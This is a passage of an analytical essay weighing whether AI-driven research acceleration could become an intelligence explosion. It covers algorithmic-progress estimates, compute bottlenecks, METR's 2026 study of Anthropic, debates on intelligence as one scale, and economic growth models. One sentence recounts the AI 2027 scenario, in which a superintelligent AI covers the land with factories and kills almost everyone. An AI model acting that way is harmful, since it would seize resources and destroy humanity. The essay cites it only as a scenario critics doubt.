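Diminishing returns are one of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt. Another is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process of self-improvement. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm's steps but not the rest, the algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. Machines would also need minerals, factories and electricity, which could not plausibly all become thousands of times easier to obtain overnight.

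Bottlenecks of this kind limit an explosion, but they still allow a tenfold speed-up, and the tenth of the work that AI can't do can shrink. If later systems learn to do half of it, the limit rises from tenfold to twentyfold. Thorstad's point about physical limits has the same weakness, because although transistors are approaching the size of atoms, AI can improve for some time without smaller ones.

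His last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. Computing power grew exponentially in all five, while performance improved only linearly.

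Part of this is an effect of the scales, since a straight line in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad anticipates something like this and invites his opponents to produce a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR has since published one, the time horizon, which has grown at least roughly in proportion to the computation used to train the largest models, although better algorithms account for part of the growth. Thorstad could fairly reply that the time horizon covers mostly well-defined software tasks, and that a task twice as long doesn't necessarily require twice the intelligence.

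### Estimates for AI software

For AI software too, the most useful quantity is $\lambda/\beta$, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Several authors call this ratio $r$, which is confusing because $r$ is also the exponent in the growth equation.

Anson Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is one and a half doublings of efficiency a year. If research effort doubled once a year, the ratio of efficiency doublings to effort doublings would be 1.5, and an explosion would be possible. If effort doubled every six months, the ratio would be 0.75, too low for an explosion. Nobody has good data on research effort, and the possible measures, such as papers, authors, staff at leading companies and total wages, grow at different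 rates.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared several ways of estimating such ratios in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They got a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually complete records of the changes they test. Related work by the same researchers gave about 1.4 for image recognition. The uncertainty is large, and the two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

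Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the ratio for AI software is quite likely above 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden started from the image-recognition estimate. They adjusted it upwards because research makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and downwards because a fully automated loop would lack the growing computing power that past researchers had.

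Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of the ratio is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They treat equal proportional steps within this range as equally likely, which gives about a 58 per cent chance that the ratio is above 1. They put the chance that full automation would compress three years of progress into one at roughly 60 per cent, and ten years into one at roughly 20 per cent. These figures show what follows from their assumptions, but the adjustments behind the central estimate are largely a matter of judgement, and slightly different ones would put it below 1.

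Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured improvement in efficiency comes from methods that save more computation the larger the model is. Part of the apparent improvement in software therefore depended on the growth of hardware. A company whose computing power stopped growing might get much less from the same amount of research.

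### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and automating the researchers doesn't necessarily provide more of it. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, a company could make up for a shortage of computing power with more research labour, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however many artificial researchers the company has.

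In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for computing power. They collected estimates of staff, wages and research computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, then looked at how the companies' mix of labour and computing changed as computing became cheaper. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which suggests that computing power is not a serious bottleneck.

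A second version of the estimate took into account that the leading models had become much larger. If researchers must test ideas on models close to that size, a company can run far fewer useful experiments than its total computing power suggests. The estimated elasticity then fell to about zero, which would mean that labour can't replace computing power at all. The data cover only four companies and are partly estimated, so they can't show which version is right. AI companies could investigate the disagreement by testing how often a result from a small model still holds for a large one.

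Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a formula between these extremes. As Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, it makes software progress proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing power})^{0.45}$$

With these exponents, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46 per cent. If computing power stays fixed, the feedback comes only from labour, so a ratio of 1.4 shrinks to $0.55 \times 1.4 = 0.77$, and the loop slows down. But better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which has the same effect as adding computing power. If they helped experiments as much as they help the artificial researchers, the ratio would be 1.4 again. So even if the estimate from image recognition is exactly right, the uncertainty about experiments is large enough to change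 whether the loop speeds up or slows down.

### How much research AI now does

By 2026 AI was doing enough research for companies to measure its contribution directly. Anthropic's figure for August was 26 per cent, based on an index that classifies the company's AI research tasks by how much of the work Claude does. Humans supervised even the tasks that Claude led. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated Anthropic's data to near-complete automation by the end of 2027.

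Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of tasks Claude leads does not measure how fast research moves. If Claude led the easiest quarter of the work and people still had to do the slowest part, research might barely speed up. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who expects very rapid AI progress but no runaway explosion, adds that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the tasks in Anthropic's chart but completed none of them autonomously.

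Naam puts more weight on data from OpenAI, which recorded how often its models finished real research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time was about 15 minutes, both in July and on average over the first seven months of the year. By contrast, Naam estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol's general test scores that it should succeed 80 per cent of the time on benchmark tasks lasting about four hours, roughly 16 times as long as the real research tasks.

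This is a good reason not to read benchmark results as forecasts of automated research. But the models may still have improved as researchers despite the flat line, because people tend to give better assistants harder or vaguer tasks of the same length, and they may step in to save time even when the model would eventually have succeeded. A fixed set of research tasks, repeated with each new model, would avoid this problem.

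Naam calculates that, on the best current data, the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger merely to sustain itself. To see what this could mean, suppose that the strength of the loop is the amount of further progress that each unit of progress causes. A loop at a fifth of the required strength turns one unit into

$$1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + \dots = 1.25$$

Self-improvement would then add 25 per cent to progress and die out. At a tenth of the required strength, it would add 11 per cent. Naam says that better data could change the result and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate is also for the present, and the loop could strengthen as AI takes over more of the tasks that still slow research.

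Running many AI agents in parallel adds research labour, but a thousand agents are less useful than one researcher who thinks a thousand times faster, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones and agents with the same training may have the same ideas. The parameter $\lambda$ in Jones's model represents this loss. A thousandfold increase in agents speeds up research by a factor of about 126 if $\lambda$ is 0.7, but only about 16 if it is 0.4.

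*Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested the quality of AI research more directly by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have had firm views about how to answer their own questions. Still, the result fits Walsh's distinction between performing a task well and knowing how to improve the field.

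### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge for the work.

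METR concluded that after October 2025, Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR mainly compared growth in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, before and after October 2025, and included models that Anthropic hadn't released. The table gives the main estimate and several others that help to judge it.

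| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Growth of AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's figure in its report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

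The low end of 1.1 matters because the 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty within one method, and another reasonable method could remove most of the effect. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Across all companies, the speed-up that Epoch AI found came with reasoning models in 2024, and the best score among released models has since risen at a fairly steady rate. Much of the evidence for a further change after October 2025 therefore comes from Anthropic's unreleased models.

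Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other limitations METR acknowledged. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR could also have underestimated the speed-up if automation was already accelerating progress by the end of the period.

Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures, with some estimating in informal Slack votes that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one employee's speedup doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In an earlier METR (2026) survey on AI use, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but estimated that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times.

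Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors and accelerate the whole field. This may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

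There is some reason to trust METR, because it published a result less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own public statement. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also states that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

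### AI or more computing power?

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If the pace of progress has exactly doubled, then without AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier rate. METR calls the figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports its view that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important stages of training without people. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers.

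METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. However, research uses computation for more than training finished models. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, explain that companies also spend heavily on experiments, artificial training data and models they never release. A company could therefore have greatly expanded its experiments without changing how fast its final training runs grew.

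Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power as AI made them more productive. If AI doubles researchers' productivity, they have twice as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to roughly double their computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, labour then accounts for 55 per cent of the resulting speed-up and computing power for 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent leaves 44 per cent for AI labour. The calculation assumes that extra computing power costs about the same as before. If Anthropic had to take scarce chips from paying customers, it may have added fewer, and AI labour would account for more of the speed-up.

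As a rough check on METR's result, the same formula implies that research labour would have to increase about 3.5 times to double the speed of progress with no extra computing power, since $3.5^{0.55} \approx 2$. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output, based on an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merged each day. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with his conclusion. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered a fourfold gain from an earlier model very unlikely. A gain of two to three times would fit both views, but would double the speed of progress only with more computing power.

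One could fairly credit AI with the past year's increase in computing power, because the company bought it to keep up with its newly productive researchers. But computing power costs money and takes time to install, so a speed-up that needs a matching increase in chips will reach the limits on spending much sooner than one that comes from software alone.

### A faster pace and a runaway one

Even if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, this is not yet an intelligence explosion. The case for a singularity requires progress to keep accelerating because AI keeps improving, whereas a single doubling would also be expected from a very good tool.

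In Jones's model, a tool that doubles the pace of progress does so only temporarily. Researchers find the available ideas sooner, so they reach the harder ones sooner, and progress gradually returns to the pace set by the growth of research effort. To keep the doubled pace, total human and artificial effort must keep growing twice as fast as before. For the pace to rise further without more computing power, AI must add research labour faster than ideas get harder to find.

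The table shows the speed of progress in the three cases compared with the old trend, in which efficiency doubled every eight months. All three start from that trend, with $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$. In the last column, AI takes over all research at year 0 and computing power stays fixed.

| Years after the doubling | One-off boost | Effort keeps growing twice as fast | Self-sustaining loop |
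|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 12 |

The three cases are identical at year 0, and METR's study mostly measured one average speed over about a year. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, which is some evidence against the first column. But METR said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz infers that fully automated self-improvement may be less than a year away. He calls this a naive extrapolation, and it requires the case in the third column.

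Repeating the study would help only if the measurements became more precise. METR estimates the current speed at 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If researchers repeated the study a year later with the same uncertainty, they could hardly distinguish a speedup that had faded to 1.4 times from one that had stayed at 2, and might not be able to distinguish a steady 2 from a feedback loop that had raised it to 3.4. They would have to use the same tests, include unreleased models both times, and report the speed for each period of a few months instead of one average.

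Outsiders would also need to know what went into the research. If Anthropic published how fast its experimental computing had grown, they could work out whether each unit of computing and human labour was producing more progress than before. The company could also randomly assign similar projects to teams using last year's model and teams using the newest one, then compare the results. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the gain from one generation to the next was growing or shrinking.

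The clearest test would be a period in which a company's computing power and staff stayed constant while its models took over more of its research. Progress would slow if the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ were below 1 or experiments were the bottleneck, and it would speed up if the feedback loop could sustain itself. No leading company has had such a period, and none has an obvious reason to arrange one while its competitors are still buying chips.

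## From machine intelligence to economic and social change

Even if AI research speeds itself up and produces machines far more capable than any person, society will look much the same until those machines change how people farm, build, treat illness and earn a living. Forecasters often assume that these changes would come quickly. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has one ending in which a superintelligent AI spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes this passage in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) as an example of the scenarios he has doubted since 2018. Such a fast transformation would require intelligence to work on nearly any problem and the rest of the economy to keep up with it.

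### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker declined and explained his doubts in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and finally an all-knowing superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and is limited by what it knows about the world, which it can learn only by observation and experiment.

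Kelly, the critic of Kurzweil's milestone chart, made a similar objection on his blog The Technium, where he argued that intelligence has more than one dimension. He considered the belief that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems another assumption without evidence. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney's business school, deny that humans and machines belong on one scale at all. If they are right, the familiar picture of AI passing the mouse, the average person and then Einstein makes no sense.

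Alexander replied that his argument doesn't depend on anything so philosophical. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point machines will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off but sees no reason for it to stop just below the human level. He also points out that Pinker doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and that later models could do what earlier ones couldn't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in the 2022 argument, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

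Alexander also cites statistical evidence for a single scale of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the general factor, or *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on benchmark tasks ranging from grammar to software engineering.

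Models that do better on one test tend to do better on the others, but this doesn't show that people and machines share a scale. Among children, vocabulary, height and running speed all rise with age, so one factor would explain most of the differences between a toddler and a teenager, but nobody could use it to compare a child with a horse. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with surprising errors in others, sometimes within the same area. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that any attempt to reduce it to one number would be arbitrary.

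Alexander's best reply draws on a 2017 mock paper, co-written by Garfinkel, "proving" that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has many dimensions and a snake is longer than a person but not as tall. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person, and a machine that did everything better than we do would likewise be more intelligent than us on any scale. Alexander adds that if today's models are uneven, continued improvement should eventually carry even their weakest skills past ours.

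That answers the claim that "smarter than human" is meaningless. But it relies on the weakest skills continuing to improve, and a rising average doesn't guarantee this, since gains in mathematics and programming alone can raise the average for years. Alexander's argument about a common scale also doesn't address the other half of Pinker's objection, that a machine could be better than us at every kind of thinking and still have to wait for the result of an experiment.

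Economic claims about AI often depend on a scale of intelligence too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the economic value of a steady rise in intelligence is "super-exponential". The newsletter essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that nobody has shown this scale to have equal steps, which is also a problem with combined test scores. Altman's two statements are consistent, and together they imply that the value of AI eventually rises faster than any fixed power of the money spent on it. But because he defines intelligence by spending, the claim about value must be based on observations of what the spending produces.

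### Learning from the world

Gautam Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, discusses the limits of thinking in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). His main example is the Manhattan Project, which gathered many of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos to build the atomic bomb. In the News India Times version of the column, he cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos accounted for only 4 per cent of the project's almost $2 billion cost. About 80 per cent went to the plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but also none "if there had been only scientists".

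By this accounting, replacing everyone at Los Alamos with machine geniuses that worked instantly and for free would have saved about $80 million and left more than $1.9 billion to spend. However, engineers built plants for several methods of separating uranium at the same time because nobody knew which would work, and a cleverer team might have chosen the best one at the start. Cost shares are therefore a poor guide to how much money better thinking could have saved.

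Mukunda also argues that intelligence is most useful where feedback is fast and clear. AI has changed mathematics, programming and weather forecasting first because they provide such feedback. Feedback is slower in cancer research because living systems can take years to respond to a treatment. He compares the Wright brothers with Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as theirs. Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac because he had wrongly predicted from small models how a full-sized one would fly. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

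The example supports Mukunda's point about feedback, but it also shows how intelligence can replace slow experiments with faster ones. A wind tunnel lets an engineer test a wing in minutes without risking a pilot. A capable AI might find similar shortcuts in medicine, such as a blood test that predicts after a month whether a drug will work after five years. Someone would still have to run at least one five-year trial to find out whether the blood test was reliable.

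### The part of the work that stays slow

Economists make a more general version of this argument. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, treats output as the result of many tasks that can't easily replace one another. When machines make some tasks very cheap, the others limit how much the economy can produce. Charles Jones compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The previous section described such bottlenecks within AI research, but an economy has many more.

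Suppose that a job takes 100 hours, and that AI makes 80 of those hours instantaneous while the other 20 go as slowly as before. The job now takes 20 hours, so the same workers can do five jobs in the time that one used to take. No improvement in the automated part can raise output any further. In general, if a share $s$ of the work stays slow and machines do the rest $v$ times as fast, output rises by a factor of

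$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/v}$$

The table gives this factor for several cases.

| Share that stays slow | Rest is 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0% | 2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |

If 20 per cent of the work stays slow, speeding up the rest tenfold raises output to 3.6 times its original level, and speeding it up infinitely raises output only to 5 times. A superintelligence confined to the automated part would therefore add little to what a good machine had already achieved. Software is roughly 2 per cent of US output, so by the same formula, making it free and unlimited would raise total output by about 2 per cent.

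The fivefold limit assumes that every job needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If extra automated work can partly make up for a shortage of slow work, the limit is higher. For example, it would be 25-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 if all the workers moved to the slow tasks, and there would be no limit with an elasticity of 1 or more.

The result also changes if the slow part shrinks. If nothing else changed for ten years after the first 80 per cent of the work became instantaneous, economists would record one large rise and then a plateau, and many would conclude that the remaining work had stopped further growth. If engineers then automated half of that work, the limit would double from fivefold to tenfold. If they automated all of it, this kind of limit would disappear. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, makes the same point with aircraft,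 where output per pilot doubles when the number of pilots falls from two to one and becomes infinite when it falls to none.

Growth therefore depends on how fast the remaining human work shrinks. If industry automates 2 per cent of that work each year, the limit on output rises by about 2 per cent a year, roughly the rate at which US income per person has grown since the late nineteenth century. Aghion and his co-authors use a similar mechanism to explain how so much automation could accompany such steady growth. If industry instead automated half of the remaining work every five years, the limit would rise by about 15 per cent a year.

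In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti use past automation to estimate how quickly AI might raise economic growth. They find that growth accelerates over the coming decades, but so slowly that output is only about 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been otherwise, and about 19 per cent higher in 2060. The estimate is based on a period in which machines took over physical and routine tasks one at a time, so it would be much too low if a single kind of AI could learn most of the remaining tasks at once.

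Two more technical papers both imply that an economic singularity requires human labour to become nearly unnecessary, although their conclusions look opposed. *Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024) finds that an economic singularity can't take place unless some product other than labour can completely replace labour. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows that output can become infinite in finite time even if machines and workers complement each other at any given level of automation. In the latter model, using machines produces data, which let machines take over more tasks until human labour hardly matters.

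There is also an economic reason to expect the slow part to shrink. If only 20 per cent of the work needs people and everything else is nearly free, those people can charge a great deal, and anyone who automates their work can earn a fortune. But a financial incentive isn't enough to automate every task. Some work stays human because the law requires it, as with judges, or because people want it to, as with priests and perhaps nurses. Other tasks, such as growing a tree or finding out whether a treatment is safe after ten years, take time.

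### Testing for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that an explosion in economic growth was approaching. In his model, companies combine workers with rapidly improving "information capital" (computers and software). If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, the supply of workers limits growth. If it is above 1, companies rely more and more on information capital, which they can produce in unlimited amounts, and growth accelerates. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post by Hanson, quotes Nordhaus's worked example, in which the number of workers stays constant, capital improves by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then soars after about 70 years. Wages soar too, even though workers' share of income shrinks almost to nothing, because total income grows so much.

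Nordhaus derived several predictions from the model and compared them with US data, most of which ran to between 2012 and 2015.

| What he measured | What an approaching singularity would produce | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labour | An elasticity above 1 | Close to 1, with no way to tell which side |
| Productivity growth | A rising rate | A peak in the 1950s, then only about 1% a year in 2000–14 |
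| Capital's share of income | A rise towards 100% | A rise of about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | An ever faster rise | A slow fall |
| Information technology's share of capital | A rise towards 100% | A rise, but far too slow to dominate this century |
| Productivity outside the IT industries, in case official figures missed the gains | A rising rate | No broad acceleration |

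Nordhaus defined the singularity as the point when the economy grows by more than 20 per cent a year, which in his simulation happens when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. If that share kept rising at the rate it has since 2000, it would reach 80 per cent around 2100. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises a slightly different set of tests in the published version of the paper, Nordhaus (2021). These include the price of capital, which was falling only slowly except for computers, and wage growth, which was slowing rather than speeding up as the model predicts.

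Newer figures for two of the tests are mixed. US labour productivity grew by roughly 2 to 3 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in the 2010s but no faster than in the late 1990s. Labour's share of income in non-farm businesses fell to about 54 per cent in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, which leaves about 46 per cent for capital. If capital's share rose by half a percentage point a year from there, it would not reach 80 per cent until the 2090s. Machines may not be the cause of the rise. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats a warning by the economist Matthew Rognlie that housing and companies' price markups account for much of the measured increase in capital's share.

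The tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way in the 2010s, but weaker evidence about the future. They rely on gradual signs of a process that builds up over decades, whereas growth might instead jump from one mode to another, as Hanson proposed. The elasticity between capital and labour is a particular problem because Nordhaus could measure it only for machines that had to be told what to do. If an AI could learn any office job, past data on how easily spreadsheets replaced clerks would be of little use in predicting how easily it could replace other office workers. A commenter on the forum post also notes that Nordhaus extrapolates from a short period, but still counts the results as evidence against an early singularity because periods of slow growth tend to last.

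### Slow growth and slow adoption

The economist Robert Gordon thinks slow growth is normal and the fast growth of the twentieth century was an exception. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern medicine and a few other inventions transformed almost every part of life between 1870 and 1970. Most of these changes could happen only once. Getting running water for the first time changes a household much more than later improvements to its plumbing do. He estimates that total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and about 0.6 per cent a year from 1970 to 1994. Growth rose to 1 per cent during the internet boom, then fell to 0.4 per cent from 2004 to 2014.

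In a 2012 paper, Gordon asked readers whether they would rather keep the technology of 2002 and their running water, or have everything invented since 2002 but carry water in from outside. Most people would choose the water. This is a good argument against the view that constant new electronics prove that life is changing faster than ever. But it can't show that AI will be another small improvement, because computers helped people do their jobs, while a machine that could do most jobs by itself would be at least as large a change as electricity.

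In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept the comparison with electricity and draw the sceptical conclusion that AI will transform the economy over decades, as other general technologies did. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, people's first use of those products, and the slow reorganisation of work around them. Benchmarks measure the methods, but the economy changes only after work is reorganised, and the speed of that depends on how fast people, companies and laws can adapt.

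Electric motors illustrate the delay. For decades, many factory owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came only when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the flow of work, about forty years after the first power stations.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect caution to slow adoption wherever mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Such a failure gives doctors good reason to wait for evidence before trusting the next program. In 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

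However, electricity may be a poor guide to how fast AI spreads. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but an AI that can read email, join meetings and use ordinary software needs much less preparation, and could also help companies reorganise. These advantages would matter little in hospitals and courts, where regulation and liability determine how fast AI can be adopted. Companies that sell advertising or write software have few such constraints, and those that adapt slowly can lose customers to new companies with no old habits to change.

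### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that world output could plausibly grow by more than 30 per cent a year this century. At that rate it would double in less than three years, compared with more than twenty at the current pace. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar conclusion in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) after considering nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs.

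Their argument begins with the fact that nobody can manufacture more workers. A company that doubles its machines today without hiring anyone gets much less than twice the output. If AI and robots could do all the work, it could double its whole workforce by buying more of them, and then spend the extra output on further machines. Let $\sigma_I$ be the share of output that the economy invests, $Y/K$ the output each unit of capital produces in a year and $\delta$ the share of capital that wears out. The capital stock, and output with it, then grows at a rate of

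$$g = \sigma_I \frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

In a rich economy today, investment is about a quarter of output, capital is worth about three years of output and about 5 per cent of it wears out each year. The formula gives

$$g = \frac{0.25}{3} - 0.05 \approx 0.03$$

Automating all work doesn't by itself produce explosive growth. The economy could grow by 30 per cent a year if, for example, it invested 40 per cent of its output in capital that paid for itself in one year and wore out at 10 per cent a year. Capital could pay for itself that quickly if robots and AI were cheap compared with what they produced. A robot that cost as much as a worker's yearly wage and did the same work would at first pay for itself in a year, but the value of that work would fall as companies built more robots.

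Machine workers could also do research, so technology would improve as their number rose, and each improvement would raise output per unit of capital, $Y/K$. Growth would then accelerate as the economy got larger, as it did in Kremer's model until richer people started having fewer children. But supplies of land, energy and minerals don't automatically grow with the number of machine workers, and building would still require approval. A solar panel can repay the energy used to make it within a year or two, so energy need not rule out rapid growth, but mines and power lines often take a decade to approve. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be confident in it yet.

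Their conclusion holds only if AI can replace labour broadly. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* has a similar limit, since it assumes that automation follows an S-curve and simulates the consequences. As the paper acknowledges, the largest uncertainty is an input to the model, so the results can't resolve it.

### Transformation without an explosion

The economist Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that people worry too much about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. He expects that at the present steady pace, AI will surpass people in most fields, including robotics and other physical work, within relatively few years. He notes that in about three years AI went from adding numbers unreliably to producing a claimed solution to one of mathematics' most famous open problems, and that nobody counts this as an explosion.

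Smith also doubts that steadily better AI would produce steadily faster growth. Companies adopt a technology for a given use when it becomes useful enough to pay for itself. Productivity in that use then rises quickly and levels off once the change is complete. For instance, a model that fails one task in ten might be useless for accounting, while a slightly better one could take over much of the work in a year or two. Smith cites research that found the same pattern in electrification and computer-controlled machinery.

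Smith's argument undermines the assumption that society would have plenty of time to adjust without an intelligence explosion. A machine that improves at a constant rate can still put an accountant out of work. But if each industry reaches its threshold at a different time, the national economy will grow more smoothly than any one industry. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect disruption in one occupation after another than national growth of 20 or 30 per cent a year. It also assumes that AI's progress in mathematics and programming will carry over to work where answers are hard to check.

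### Adoption, output and jobs in 2025 and 2026

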